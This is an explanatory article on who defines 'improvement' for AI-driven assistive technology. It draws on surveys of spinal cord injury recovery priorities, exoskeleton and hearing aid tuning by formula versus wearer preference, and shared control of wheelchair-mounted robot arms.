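# Who decides what counts as an improvement when AI compensates for disability

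## What "improvement" can mean for an assistive system

Assistive technology is equipment or software that helps a disabled person do something, such as a wheelchair, a hearing aid or a program that reads a screen aloud. A growing share of it runs on artificial intelligence. AI systems steer robot arms for people who cannot move their own, set the timing and force of exoskeletons (powered braces worn on the legs), finish sentences for people who type in order to speak, describe photographs to blind people and coach autistic people in social behaviour. A system that adjusts itself needs a standard of success to adjust towards, and a clinic or insurer that pays for it needs one to judge whether it helped. The people who build, prescribe, study and use these systems disagree about what that standard should be and who should set it.

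### What people with spinal cord injuries want back

Spinal cord injury researchers encountered this disagreement early and have data on it. An injury in the neck causes tetraplegia (also called quadriplegia), a loss of movement and feeling in the arms as well as the legs. An injury lower down causes paraplegia, which spares the arms. Either can also impair bladder, bowel and sexual function. In the early 2000s, most studies dealt with chest-level injuries and measured walking, according to a profile of the researcher Kim Anderson by the FES Center in Cleveland. Anderson, who has a spinal cord injury herself, thought the field was missing much of what mattered to people like her. She collected data on the question after a colleague told her he would not change his priorities until data showed he should.

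Anderson (2004) surveyed 681 people with spinal cord injuries, asking them to rank seven functions by importance to their quality of life: arm and hand function, trunk strength and balance, bladder and bowel function, sexual function, relief from chronic pain, normal sensation, and walking. Quadriplegic people ranked arm and hand function first, while paraplegic people ranked sexual function first. Both groups also gave weight to bladder and bowel function. Neither group ranked walking first, though it was not far behind among paraplegic people. *The health and life priorities of individuals with spinal cord injury* (Simpson, Eng and colleagues, 2012) reports that 45% of the paraplegic respondents ranked sexual function first or second, and 38% ranked walking first or second.

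In 2005 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, part of the US National Academies, observed that most people understood a cure for spinal cord injury as walking again. The committee printed a reply from John Bollinger of the Paralyzed Veterans of America, who said, "Walking again is not my 'gold standard.'" He said he would take a pill that let him walk, but that his daily problems were pressure sores and dexterity.

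A later review by Simpson and colleagues, covering 24 surveys and 5,262 people, confirms only part of Anderson's result. People with tetraplegia most wanted arm and hand function in four of the five surveys that offered it as an option. People with paraplegia had no clear top priority among walking, sexual function, and bladder and bowel function, though in one survey from 1976 just over half of them put the use of their legs first.

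Newer surveys from Asia and the Middle East rank walking higher and sexual function much lower than earlier ones did. Lam, Koljonen and colleagues (2022), in *Functional recovery priorities and community rehabilitation service preferences*, asked 74 people in Hong Kong to rank Anderson's seven functions. Walking came fourth among those with tetraplegia and second, after bladder and bowel function, among those with paraplegia. In Saudi Arabia, Ullah, Qureshi and colleagues (2024), in *Functional priorities of individuals with spinal cord injury*, found that walking was the most common first choice among 101 people, three quarters of them paraplegic, though only 26.7% chose it. Sexual function came last in both places. Lam and colleagues suspect that a Confucian reluctance to discuss sex played a part, but a ranking can't show whether respondents care less about sexual function or are only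 less willing to say they care.

Time since injury also seems to affect how people rank walking, but two studies found opposite patterns. In Hong Kong, tetraplegic people within three years of their injury ranked walking higher (median rank 2.5) than those injured longer ago (median rank 4). Among the Saudi respondents, walking mattered more to people injured at least three years earlier. The Hong Kong subgroups had only 16 and 32 members, so the difference between them is weak evidence.

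People's stated priorities also depend on how researchers ask about them. In 2008, Ditunno, Patrick and colleagues used a trading game in which panels had to agree on how to spread imagined levels of independence across different functions. Eight of the nine panels of people with spinal cord injuries gave walking priority early in the game, as did two of the three panels of professionals. In the review by Simpson and colleagues, pain ranked near the bottom when researchers asked people to order the functions they wanted back, but near the top in the two surveys that listed it among needs in life generally.

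The most recent survey, *Gaps in recovery priorities between individuals with spinal cord injury* (Samejima, Miyashita and colleagues, 2026), compared how 103 people with spinal cord injuries in Japan ranked their priorities with how 85 health professionals there thought they would. The patients chose bladder, bowel and sexual function, skin problems and temperature regulation more often than the professionals expected. The professionals overestimated how often patients would choose arm and hand function, trunk stability, mental health and, by the widest margin, blood pressure control. Most of the professionals were therapists in hospitals, where a sudden drop in blood pressure can halt a session, and they may have been thinking of tetraplegic patients when they answered. The two groups did not differ significantly on standing and walking.

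The surveys show that many people with spinal cord injuries want to walk, and in some countries more people want this than anything else. Most of the surveys also find that people with tetraplegia want to use their hands, and that bladder and bowel function matter a great deal to nearly everyone. Because researchers mostly measured walking, they were unlikely to notice either of these priorities.

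### Success criteria, proxies and the normal

A success criterion is the standard people use to build or tune an assistive system, or to judge whether it has helped. It is a designer-defined norm when developers, clinicians or funders set it, often based on how nondisabled people function, and a user-defined goal when the disabled person who uses the system chooses it. A criterion can be both. For example, walking was a designer-defined norm in the research that Anderson objected to, but also the personal goal of many of her respondents.

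Researchers can't measure quality of life directly, so they rely on proxies that are easier to measure, as calories burned can stand in for ease of walking. A proxy may be a poor guide to what matters. For instance, willingness to accept a device may not show how much people want the function it restores. In *Perception of Brain-Computer Interface Implantation Surgery for Motor, Sensory, and Autonomic Restoration*, Lin, Tran and colleagues (2025) asked 71 people who had had a stroke or a spinal cord injury whether they would undergo surgery to place electrodes on the brain, from which a computer could read commands for moving a limb or a prosthesis. Willingness was high, but it did not correlate with how much function the implant would restore or with the person's own priorities for recovery. A company that counted sign-ups would therefore learn little about which functions its customers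 most wanted back. Lin and colleagues see the findings partly as good news for the first commercial implants and partly as a warning that hopeful patients are open to exploitation.

Normal function is functioning typical of the species or of some reference group, used as a measure of health or need. Philosophers disagree about how much moral weight it should have. In practice, much depends on the choice of reference group. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) object to testing sign language AI against hearing interpreters, when deaf people who sign every day are the obvious experts. The reference can also be the patient's own past functioning. After listening to people like Bollinger, the Institute of Medicine committee widened its definition of a cure to include sensation, bladder, bowel and sexual function, pain and depression. Its ultimate goal was still to return each person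 to their level of function before the injury.

Normalisation means making a person look, move or communicate more like nondisabled people, whether or not this serves the person's own goals. For example, training an autistic adult to hold eye contact is normalisation, whether it helps them get through a job interview or only makes other people comfortable.

### Two models of disability, and technoableism

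The medical model treats disability as a deficit in a person's body or mind, caused by disease, injury or atypical development. Medicine and engineering are supposed to cure the deficit or compensate for it, so success means getting closer to normal function. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) traces assistive technology back to this model through rehabilitation engineering. The model suits some problems well, such as pressure sores, which are faults in the body that no change in public attitudes will heal.

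The social model separates the impairment, such as a leg that does not move, from the disability, which arises when a person with that impairment faces stairs, timetables, forms and attitudes that do not accommodate them. On this view, a wheelchair user who cannot get upstairs is disabled by the building, and a lift is as much a remedy as an exoskeleton. The model also affects how to read the surveys. Lam and colleagues expect that accessible streets and public transport will affect how content people are with using a wheelchair for life. If they are right, a high rank for walking partly reflects how inaccessible streets and transport are. Tang and colleagues extend the point to official categories, arguing that the choice of diagnostic standard helps determine who counts as disabled.

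Ashley Shew, a philosopher of technology, coined the word technoableism for a belief in the power of technology that treats the elimination of disability as a good thing to strive for. Her book *Against Technoableism* challenges the assumption that disability is a problem for technology to solve. Because technoableism is an attitude, it can be present in one use of a device and absent from another. A paraplegic woman who wears an exoskeleton to reach high shelves need not hold any such belief, but makers who promote the device as an escape from the wheelchair, to people who get on perfectly well in one, probably do.

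### Where a standard gets into a system

A system can have a success criterion that nobody wrote down. The criterion can enter at several stages, some of them years before a user sees the product.

The earliest decision is which problem to work on. Anderson's colleagues had chosen walking before they recruited any participants, and funding can also favour that choice. A university orthopaedics department's Get Up and Walk Campaign paid for the Hong Kong survey, in which tetraplegic people ranked walking fourth.

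Systems that learn from examples pick up another standard from their training data and its labels. A program that describes pictures to blind people usually learns from descriptions that sighted people wrote. Tang and colleagues point out that in doing this, developers treat sighted people as the authority on what a good description contains and overlook how blind people make sense of a scene.

Training also requires an objective function, a quantity to maximize or minimize. Suppose developers want to clean up recordings of people who stutter, and they reward a program for output that resembles fluent speech. Each repetition the program removes then counts as progress. The objective function doesn't measure whether the speaker minded the repetition or whether the result still sounds like them.

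Default settings matter because many people never change them. Clinics typically set a hearing aid's amplification using a formula based on the wearer's hearing test. A wearer who does not come back for adjustments keeps the standard of good hearing built into that formula.

Improvement can also mean a better result on a trial's outcome measure. Jang and colleagues list task completion, error reduction and "time-to-independence" among the measures that dominated early evaluations. In studies they cite, some wheelchair users found a device not worth the effort and preferred to have a carer do the job. Under time-to-independence, that choice counts as a failure of the device, even if the participant's day goes better because of it.

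The last stage is the rule for approval or payment. According to Lam and colleagues, government funding in Hong Kong usually covers only the basic model of an essential device. A feature that a user values highly but officials don't consider essential is then available only to those who can pay for it themselves.

These stages can work against one another. A team might consult disabled people closely about which problem to solve and then train on labels from outsiders, or offer a wide range of settings on a device that no insurer will cover. Tang and colleagues complain that disabled people most often take part by supplying data or giving feedback after the fact, with little say over how developers collect and interpret that data.

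### One definition and what grew around it

An official US definition of assistive technology dates from the Technology-Related Assistance Act of 1988, which Jang and colleagues quote as covering tools used to "increase, maintain, or improve functional capabilities". They argue that this wording put the medical model into policy and that researchers and evaluators followed it, treating disability as a deficit in the person, a device as the remedy, and completing a task without relying on anyone else as the sign of success.

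The quoted phrase does not require all of that. Someone can improve a functional capability with a helper at their side, and "maintain" does not require reaching the level of nondisabled people. The narrower reading came from the habits of the people who applied the definition. Engineers knew how to count completed tasks, and a task is easier to attribute to a device when the person completes it without help. The definition did specify that a capability of the person should improve, which left no obvious place for success criteria such as friendship or having some say in one's own care.

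To see how researchers now talk about these aims, Jang and colleagues searched the main computing venues for work on disability and social life from January 2011 to June 2025. Filtering and manual screening cut the 8,731 results to 605 papers. The first author picked 90 that dealt in depth with the social side of disability and technology, drew 362 concepts from them, and grouped the concepts into broader themes. The papers often confused autonomy with independence, using "autonomy" to mean doing things without help. In self-determination theory, the theory of motivation that Jang and colleagues draw on, autonomy means volition, or acting in accordance with one's own values and interests.

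A person can easily gain independence while losing autonomy. A man who loses his personal assistant and has to manage alone with a robot arm is more independent, but he has less autonomy if he would rather have kept the assistant. This kind of independence also tends to depend on help that nobody counts. Jang and colleagues point out that a power wheelchair user travels "independently" thanks to paved roads, electricity and a repair service, and they cite studies of the friends and relatives who keep accessible systems running at home. They propose "relational sovereignty", a person's recognised power to decide when to rely on others and on what terms, as a better aim than autonomy.

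One person chose the 90 papers for their conceptual richness, so the sample is not representative and cannot show how common the confusion is in the field. It also excludes purely technical work. That probably makes the result more telling, because these are the papers whose writers thought hardest about the social side of disability, and even there "autonomy" often meant managing alone.

### Who might set the standard

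If the standard is open to choice, someone or something has to supply it. There are four main candidates:

- Experts on typical functioning, such as clinicians and rehabilitation engineers, would judge a system by how near it brings a person to normal function.
- The individual user would judge it by goals that he or she has chosen.
- Disabled people collectively would set the standard through their own organisations, or through participatory design, in which the people who will use a system share in decisions about it.
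- A general account of well-being would supply one standard for disabled and nondisabled people alike, drawn from a theory of what makes a life go well.

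## Exoskeletons and hearing aids: settings chosen by formula or by the wearer

Powered exoskeletons and hearing aids need to be adjusted for each wearer. Researchers in both fields have tried settings calculated from measurements of the wearer's body and settings the wearer picks by feel or by ear. The hearing aid trials enrolled people with hearing loss, but exoskeleton researchers have worked mostly with nondisabled volunteers, so their results are a better guide to how each method works than to how it would benefit disabled people.

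### Tuning an exoskeleton by energy cost

A powered leg exoskeleton uses motors to help turn a joint, usually the ankle or the hip, in time with the wearer's steps. Engineers describe the help within one stride as a curve of torque (turning force) against time. Four numbers are often enough to define the curve: the peak torque, when in the stride it occurs, how quickly the torque rises and how quickly it falls. The best values differ between wearers, and a badly timed push can work against the leg.

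In 2017 engineers at Carnegie Mellon University published a method for finding these numbers automatically, called human-in-the-loop optimization, which the university announced in *Carnegie Mellon Develops Landmark Achievement in Walking Technology* (Kulick, 2017). The wearer walks on a treadmill in a mask that measures the gases in each breath, from which researchers calculate metabolic rate, the energy the body uses per second. *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, by Poggensee and Collins, describes a version in which a search program draws a batch of torque curves at random from around its current best estimate, and the wearer walks with each one for two minutes. The program ranks the curves by metabolic rate, moves its estimate towards those with lower rates and draws another batch, from a narrower range as the estimate becomes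 more certain. It searches for the settings θ that minimize its objective function E(θ), the wearer's metabolic rate when walking with those settings.

Poggensee and Collins trained 15 people with no experience of assistive devices. On the first day, a standard torque curve, averaged from ten pilot participants, cut their metabolic rate by 10% compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. In the group whose settings a program kept refining over five days of training, the same standard curve eventually saved 31% and the customised one saved 39%. Practice therefore produced about half of the total saving, and customised settings about a quarter. Participants needed about 109 minutes of assisted walking to come close to their best, longer than most exoskeleton experiments last. Many of them disliked the assistance at first and had a better opinion of it by the end, though the researchers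 did not measure preference directly.

The comparison with a switched-off device isolates the motors' contribution. A person deciding whether to wear an exoskeleton would want a comparison with ordinary shoes, which would show a smaller saving because the device adds weight to the legs.

*Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) explains why engineers settled on this measure. Reducing the muscles' work should reduce the calories burned, and a laboratory can measure calories objectively, unlike comfort or a feeling of stability. There is also evidence that people naturally walk in ways that save energy, for example by choosing the step width that uses the least. Engineers could adopt the measure for these reasons without asking wearers whether they wanted to burn fewer calories.

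Energy use has little meaning as a measure for some wearers. Atalante, an exoskeleton made by the French company Wandercraft, has 12 motorised joints and moves the legs of people who cannot move them. Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) recorded the energy use of people walking in it for *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*. They could not tell from the data which gaits those people preferred, because the wearer does not have to put any effort into walking.

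### Whether wearers can feel the saving

Medrano and colleagues tested whether people notice the savings that engineers work to obtain. They used a measure from psychophysics, the study of how physical changes relate to what people perceive. This measure, the just noticeable difference, is the smallest change a person can detect reliably, which here means answering correctly 75% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

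Ten able-bodied people, with an average age of 22.5, walked on a treadmill in ankle exoskeletons. Every two minutes, the researchers changed the timing, strength and duration of the exoskeletons' push, which changed how much energy walking took. The wearer gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to indicate whether their exertion was higher than before. Most participants made about 100 comparisons over several days.

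For each person, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating the measured change in metabolic rate, x (in percent), to the probability of the answer "higher":

P("higher") = 0.02 + 0.96 / (1 + e^(−βx))

The 0.02 allows for lapses of attention. The remaining unknown, β, sets the curve's steepness. A perceptive person has a steep curve because even a small change moves their answers well away from guesswork. With the other values fixed, the just noticeable difference is about 1.155 divided by β.

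The average threshold for noticing an energy saving was 22.7%. Medrano and colleagues put the saving from the best exoskeletons at about 14% compared with wearing no exoskeleton, and the average saving in a decade of studies at 9.6%. With the average threshold, a wearer would have a 61% chance of correctly noticing a 9.6% saving and about a 66% chance of noticing a 14% saving, both only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

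Individual thresholds ranged from 6.4% for the most sensitive participant to 69.9% for the least. Three of the ten participants had thresholds below 9.6% and would probably notice the benefit of a typical device. The higher thresholds are the least certain because the exoskeleton could not change anyone's energy use enough to test them properly. Researchers in this field usually recommend about 300 comparisons per person, three times as many as these participants made. Medrano and colleagues think the resulting errors, if anything, made people look more sensitive than they are.

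An exoskeleton can be useful even if the wearer can't feel the energy it saves. People take tablets for high blood pressure without feeling any different. Someone who can only walk for twenty minutes before she has to sit down might get another three minutes from an exoskeleton, and that would matter to her even if no single step felt easier. Two-minute trials can't detect a benefit that builds up over an afternoon. The body may also respond to changes that people can't report. In earlier experiments that Medrano and colleagues cite, walkers shifted towards ways of moving that used less energy, even when the difference was only about 5%.

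The result counts against the idea that people will want an exoskeleton because it saves them energy. They put up with its price, weight and appearance from the first day, and most would not notice the saving in a short trial. The result is also a reason not to treat a lower metabolic rate as evidence that walking feels easier. Elliott Rouse, one of the researchers, is quoted in the University of Michigan's *Choosing exoskeleton settings like a Pandora radio station* as saying, "I think our field overemphasizes testing with metabolic rate."

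Nobody knows whether the threshold is similar for people who find walking hard. Someone who uses much more energy per step than most people might notice a change more easily, or might be so used to the effort that they notice it less.

### Learning from the wearer's choices

A program can tune an exoskeleton by asking what the wearer likes instead of measuring their breath. The main reason to do this, according to Liu, Li and colleagues' (2026) survey of the field, *Embodied Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance*, is that fatigue, balance and comfort all affect how an exoskeleton feels, and no single physiological measure captures them. Few people can rate a gait's comfort from 0 to 100 and give the same number an hour later, but they find it easier to say which of two gaits they prefer.

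Preference learning works from such comparisons. Tucker and colleagues built an algorithm called CoSpar for choosing among gaits that they had calculated in advance for Atalante. It rests on the assumption that each gait x has a utility f(x), a number for how much the wearer likes it. Nobody can observe this number, and the wearer's impression of it varies a little from trial to trial. The probability that a wearer prefers gait A to gait B is then

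P(A over B) = Φ[(f(A) − f(B)) / (√2 σ)]

where σ is the amount of random variation in the wearer's impressions and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two gaits are equally good, the probability is 50%. The further apart they are, the more predictable the answer.

The program starts with a range of possible utility functions, each of which assigns similar utilities to similar gaits. After each answer, it gives more weight to the functions under which that answer was likely. To choose the next gait, it draws one function at random according to these weights and picks the gait with the highest utility under that function. The program therefore often tries gaits that are probably good, but it still occasionally tries gaits it has little information about.

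For example, suppose that before any comparisons, a wearer is equally likely to like short, medium or long steps best. A wearer who likes short steps best has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for short, medium and long steps. One who likes medium steps best has utilities of 1, 2 and 1, and one who likes long steps best has 0, 1 and 2. Suppose also that √2 σ equals 1, so that the wearer chooses the better of two gaits 84% of the time when their utilities differ by one point.

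The wearer tries short steps, then medium ones, and prefers medium. Someone who likes short steps best would give this answer 16% of the time, and someone who likes medium or long steps best would give it 84% of the time. The program multiplies each starting probability by the matching figure and rescales the results to add up to 100%. It then draws one of the three possibilities at random. Suppose it draws "long". The wearer tries long steps next and again prefers medium.

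| The wearer likes best | At the start | After preferring medium to short | After preferring medium to long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 33.3% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Medium steps | 33.3% | 45.7% | 72.6% |
| Long steps | 33.3% | 45.7% | 13.7% |

Medium steps are now the most likely preference, though far from certain. Short steps have become slightly more likely again, because the second answer counted against long steps and matched what a wearer who likes short steps would say. If the wearer later contradicts an earlier answer, the percentages move back somewhat and the search continues.

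CoSpar also accepts suggestions. After a trial, the wearer can ask for a slightly longer step, and the program records this as a preference for the longer step over the one just tried. It can give this preference less weight than a direct comparison.

Tucker and colleagues tested the method on three able-bodied people, with 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person walked 20 trials and compared each one with the trial before, since people had trouble remembering more than two. Afterwards they walked with the step lengths that the program rated best, middling and worst, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. All three rankings matched the program's. The best step length differed slightly between the three people. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extends the method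 to many settings at once. Its algorithm, LineCoSpar, searches along one line through the possible combinations at a time. Its users also had different preferences.

### How stable wearers' preferences are

A wearer's preference is only useful for tuning if it stays roughly the same from one day to the next. Kim Ingraham, David Remy and Elliott Rouse examined this in 2022 with ankle exoskeletons. Exoskeleton Report's *letting exoskeleton users choose their own settings dynamic walking 2020* (2022) puts the number of participants at 24. Each wearer walked on a treadmill and touched points on a blank grid on a tablet. One direction on the grid changed the size of the push and the other its timing, but the researchers didn't tell the wearers this. The University of Michigan's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* reports that newcomers took an average of one minute and 45 seconds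 to settle on a favourite, and that Ingraham was surprised at how precisely they identified it. Height and weight, which clinicians often use for tuning, had no effect on what people chose.

Preferences were repeatable within the experiment but changed with experience. Newcomers wanted more assistance as they got used to the device, and experienced exoskeleton users wanted much more than newcomers did. Some of Poggensee and Collins's participants also disliked the assistance at first. These findings suggest that a first session captures a beginner's preference, so a clinic that tuned the device only then would probably leave the assistance too weak.

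The next study from the same laboratory, *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* (2023), extended the approach to four settings. A program offered the wearer two torque curves at a time, chosen with the help of a neural network trained on the earlier participants' preferences. Fourteen people made 50 choices each. In a final test, they picked the program's curve over a randomly generated one about nine times out of ten. Because the comparison was only with random curves, the test shows that the program found a good setting, but not whether it found the best one.

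In *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025) had eight healthy people walk in a hip exoskeleton and make 12 choices, each between two torque curves that they tried for 20 seconds apiece. The researchers then tested each person's final curve against altered versions of it. Most people still preferred their own curve when the size or timing of the peak changed. When the researchers altered how quickly the torque rose, four of the eight did not consistently prefer their own curve, so this setting may not have mattered much to them. People also tended to choose curves that pushed in the direction the leg was already moving.

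Ramella and colleagues assumed that how much a wearer likes a combination of settings is a weighted sum of the six settings. Under this formula, increasing a setting is always better or always worse, so it can't represent someone who prefers a medium amount, like the wearer in the example above. They list this assumption as a limitation of the study, along with the single walking speed and the lack of energy measurements.

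Two studies from 2026 did measure energy use. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 11 people without gait impairments a thumbstick to adjust four timings of a hip exoskeleton. They took an average of 10.9 minutes to find a setting they liked, which reduced their metabolic rate by 16.6% compared with wearing the device with its motors giving no torque. Schäfer and colleagues estimate the saving at 13.1% compared with not wearing the device, which is in the middle of the range for hip exoskeletons. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned six settings in 20 rounds of paired choices. The chosen settings reduced metabolic rate by 14.5 to 15.4% compared with unassisted walking.

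People who choose by feel can evidently get much of the energy saving that engineers look for, even though they can't reliably perceive it. One explanation is that comfort and energy saving go together over most of the range of settings, since a push against the leg's motion is both uncomfortable and tiring. In the experiment by Schäfer and colleagues, shifting any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use. If many settings save about the same amount of energy, letting the wearer choose among them sacrifices little of the saving.

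The same participants filled in a short questionnaire on their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control of one's own movements. They felt less in control with the assistance on, even though they had chosen its settings. The average score was 0.49 out of 1 with assistance and 0.80 with the motors passive. They were all new to exoskeletons and answered early in the session, so their sense of agency might return with practice.

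Some evidence that wearers' preferences are consistent is partly a result of how those preferences were collected. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (2026), nine healthy adults rated the assistance at different walking speeds and arm loads and also compared settings directly. If someone preferred the setting they had rated lower, they repeated the rating and the comparison until the two agreed. This gives the program cleaner data but removes the conflicting answers that would show how firm the preference was.

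### Amputees and stroke survivors

Tucker, Ramella, Schäfer and their colleagues all recruited people without walking impairments. Liu and colleagues also concentrate on healthy adults in their survey, and they note that long tuning sessions are tiring, which limits their use with patients. Studies of disabled wearers are small, and in most of them a clinician does the tuning.

In *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control*, a 27-year-old man with an above-knee amputation tried a high and a low value of each setting on a powered leg and gave his preferences. A prosthetist then adjusted the leg using both those preferences and clinical judgement. This was a single case, and the two communicated more easily because they already knew each other well.

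Two other studies suggest that amputees, like the nondisabled volunteers, value things that the usual measurements miss. *Walking Ankle Biomechanics of Individuals With Transtibial Amputations* tested a powered ankle that people with below-knee amputations controlled with the muscles of the residual limb. They significantly preferred it to their own unpowered prosthesis, although peak power did not differ significantly between the two. They may have liked the greater range of movement, or being able to control the ankle at will, which also leads some users of robot arms to accept worse task performance. In *Biomechanical effects of adding an articulating toe joint*, prosthesis users compared a foot with its flexible toe joint free and locked. Only four of them preferred the same version for all six tasks. Most people favoured the flexible toe on uneven ground and on no other task, so a single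 setting would have suited few of them all day.

For stroke survivors, the standard still comes mainly from clinicians or from how nondisabled people move. In *Implementation of a unilateral hip flexion exosuit to aid paretic limb advancement*, physical therapists operated a soft hip exosuit that spared them from lifting patients' weak legs forward by hand. In *Wearable robotic device for upper limb recovery and predictive algorithms*, a trial protocol published in September 2026, researchers plan to train an AI algorithm on the arm movements of healthy volunteers and use it to set how much help each stroke patient's arm receives. The stated goal is for patients to move as much like the volunteers as possible.

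Here, normal function is the target of the algorithm itself. There are reasons for this in rehabilitation, where patients and therapists hope the patient will recover ordinary movement, and the patient can't yet know which settings will have helped most after three months. This target is harder to defend for someone whose arm will not recover further and who has found an odd-looking way to lift a cup. The trial will also study whether patients find the suit usable and acceptable, but their answers are not part of the algorithm's target.

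### Hearing aids: an audiologist's formula against the wearer's ear

Hearing aid researchers have compared settings chosen by the wearer with settings chosen by a professional, among people who need hearing aids and use them in daily life. Exoskeleton research lacks such a comparison.

An audiologist begins with a hearing test, playing tones at several pitches and noting the quietest one the person can hear at each pitch. A prescription formula converts these results into gain, the amount of amplification in decibels. One of the oldest, the half-gain rule, sets gain at about half the hearing loss, so a person with a loss of 40 decibels at some pitch gets about 20 decibels of gain there. Newer formulas also apply compression, which gives loud sounds less gain than quiet ones, so the aid amplifies a whisper more than a slammed door. With a thin microphone in the ear canal, the audiologist can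 check that the aid delivers the prescribed sound, and then adjust it if the wearer complains.

NAL-NL2, a widely used hearing aid formula from Australia's National Acoustic Laboratories, is designed to make speech as intelligible as possible without making sounds louder overall than they would be to a person with normal hearing. Its developers also adjusted it to reflect the preferences of earlier wearers. For example, it prescribes slightly less amplification for women than for men because women on average chose less. An audiologist who follows the formula is therefore partly applying other people's preferences.

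*Validation of a Self-Fitting Method for Over-the-Counter Hearing Aids* (Sabin, Van Tasell and colleagues, 2020) compared this kind of fitting with adjustment by ear. Seventy-five people with hearing loss wore hearing aids in daily life for about a month. Thirty-seven used the audiologist's settings and had only limited control. The other 38 chose their own settings with two wheels on a screen. Each wheel changed gain and compression at many pitches at once, so the wearers didn't have to adjust dozens of values that would have meant nothing to them.

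On average, the wearers' settings came within 1.8 decibels of the audiologist's overall and within 5.6 decibels in individual pitch bands. The people who chose for themselves reported better sound quality, but pride in their own work could explain that. In a blind comparison, which is better evidence, they preferred their own settings only slightly. The groups did not differ on standard questionnaires about the benefit of the aids, or in how well they understood speech in noise. Some of the researchers worked for Bose, the audio company that was developing the product.

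*Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid Compared With an Audiologist-Fitted Hearing Aid* (De Sousa, Manchaiah and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomized trial of 64 adults who had noticed mild to moderate hearing loss themselves. Everyone received the same model of hearing aid. One group set it up alone with a phone app, and an audiologist fitted it for the other group. After two weeks at home, participants could get help and further adjustments for another four weeks. The main measure was a questionnaire on how often they had trouble hearing in everyday situations, such as a conversation in a noisy room. The other measures were a questionnaire on benefit and satisfaction, and tests of understanding speech in noise.

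After two weeks, the self-fitting group reported somewhat better results on both questionnaires but did no better on the speech tests. By six weeks there was no meaningful difference on any measure. A 2024 follow-up also found none among participants who returned about eight months after the fitting. Members of the team had ties to the company that sold the device. Participants also knew who had fitted their aids, which may have influenced their questionnaire answers. This knowledge was less likely to affect the speech tests, which showed no difference.

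In the trial by Sabin and colleagues, wearers decided by ear what sounded good. In the trial by De Sousa and colleagues, an app tested the wearer's hearing and used the results to set the aid, so a formula still supplied the starting point even though no professional was present. The second trial is good evidence that adults with mild to moderate hearing loss can do without an audiologist's appointment, but much weaker evidence that they should do without the audiologist's formula. Neither trial applies to children or to people with severe hearing loss, for whom fitting mistakes are more serious.

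### Harms that a wearer may not notice

A person comparing two settings for 20 seconds can judge only what they notice in that time. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that the knee rolls and slides as it bends, while a simple mechanical hinge turns about a fixed point. The mismatch makes the exoskeleton shift against the leg and can increase the load inside the joint. Wearers may feel pressure or rubbing, but there is no reason to expect them to notice a small extra load on cartilage before it has done damage. People with a spinal cord injury who have lost sensation in their legs may not even feel a strap that is causing a pressure sore, so a method based entirely on comfort takes no account of the part of their body most at risk.

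Loud sound also damages hearing gradually, and someone who enjoys strong amplification may get no warning. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2022 rule for over-the-counter hearing aids therefore limits their maximum output to 111 decibels, or 117 if the device automatically turns down loud sounds. The wearer can choose any setting below the limit. New users can also choose too little amplification because ordinary sounds seem harsh after years of hearing them faintly. An output limit doesn't correct this, but a reminder to readjust the aid after a few weeks might.

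Wearers may also overlook settings they would have liked better. In the study by Schäfer and colleagues, some participants tried values on only one side of the starting point, and nearly all changed one timing at a time. Schäfer and colleagues recommend that a program guide the search and the wearer judge the results, possibly alongside sensor measurements.

In the exoskeleton experiments, Ramella and colleagues allowed peak torques only between 5 and 8 newton metres, and Schäfer and colleagues fixed theirs at 12, about 17% of what the hip muscles produce in normal walking. Both teams set these values with comfort in mind. Setting a limit to protect the joints would require measuring joint load over months of use by people who depend on the device.

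## Robot arms with shared control: task performance or the user's control

A robot arm mounted on a wheelchair can pick up a cup or bring a fork to the mouth of someone who cannot use their own arms, but steering it is slow. Placing the gripper anywhere at any angle takes six kinds of movement, three to position it and three to turn it. A joystick usually controls only two or three of these at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes, such as from moving the gripper sideways to rotating it. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (Kronhardt, Pascher and Gerken, 2023) cites research in which people spent about 18% of their task time switching modes. Three daily users in that research had stopped using the arm for basic tasks such as eating because of the switching, and relied on carers instead.

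Software can do some or all of the steering of a robot arm. The user then usually gives fewer commands and often finishes the task sooner, but has less control over what the arm does. Several studies, most of which included disabled users, have tested how much of this help people want.

### How the user and the software share control

In shared autonomy, also called shared control, a machine acts on a combination of its user's commands and its own. In one system that Kronhardt and colleagues describe, the user only indicates an object and the arm picks it up. In another, for pouring water, the software keeps the mouth of the bottle above the glass while the user controls the tilt. In the lightest kind of help, the user controls all the movement and the software only switches modes.

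Many systems blend the two sets of commands in a weighted average:

output = α × robot command + (1 − α) × user command

Each command is a velocity, with a direction and a speed. The weight α (alpha) ranges from 0, where the user steers alone, which engineers call teleoperation, to 1, where the software steers alone.

Suppose a user pushes the joystick to move the gripper right at 10 centimetres per second, while the software commands the same speed forwards, towards a cup. With α = 0.5, the gripper moves 5 centimetres right and 5 forwards each second, 45 degrees away from the user's intended direction. With α = 0.8, it moves 2 centimetres right and 8 forwards, about 76 degrees away. If the user had also pushed towards the cup at the same speed, α would have made no difference to the movement. How much control the user loses therefore depends on both α and how far the two commands disagree.

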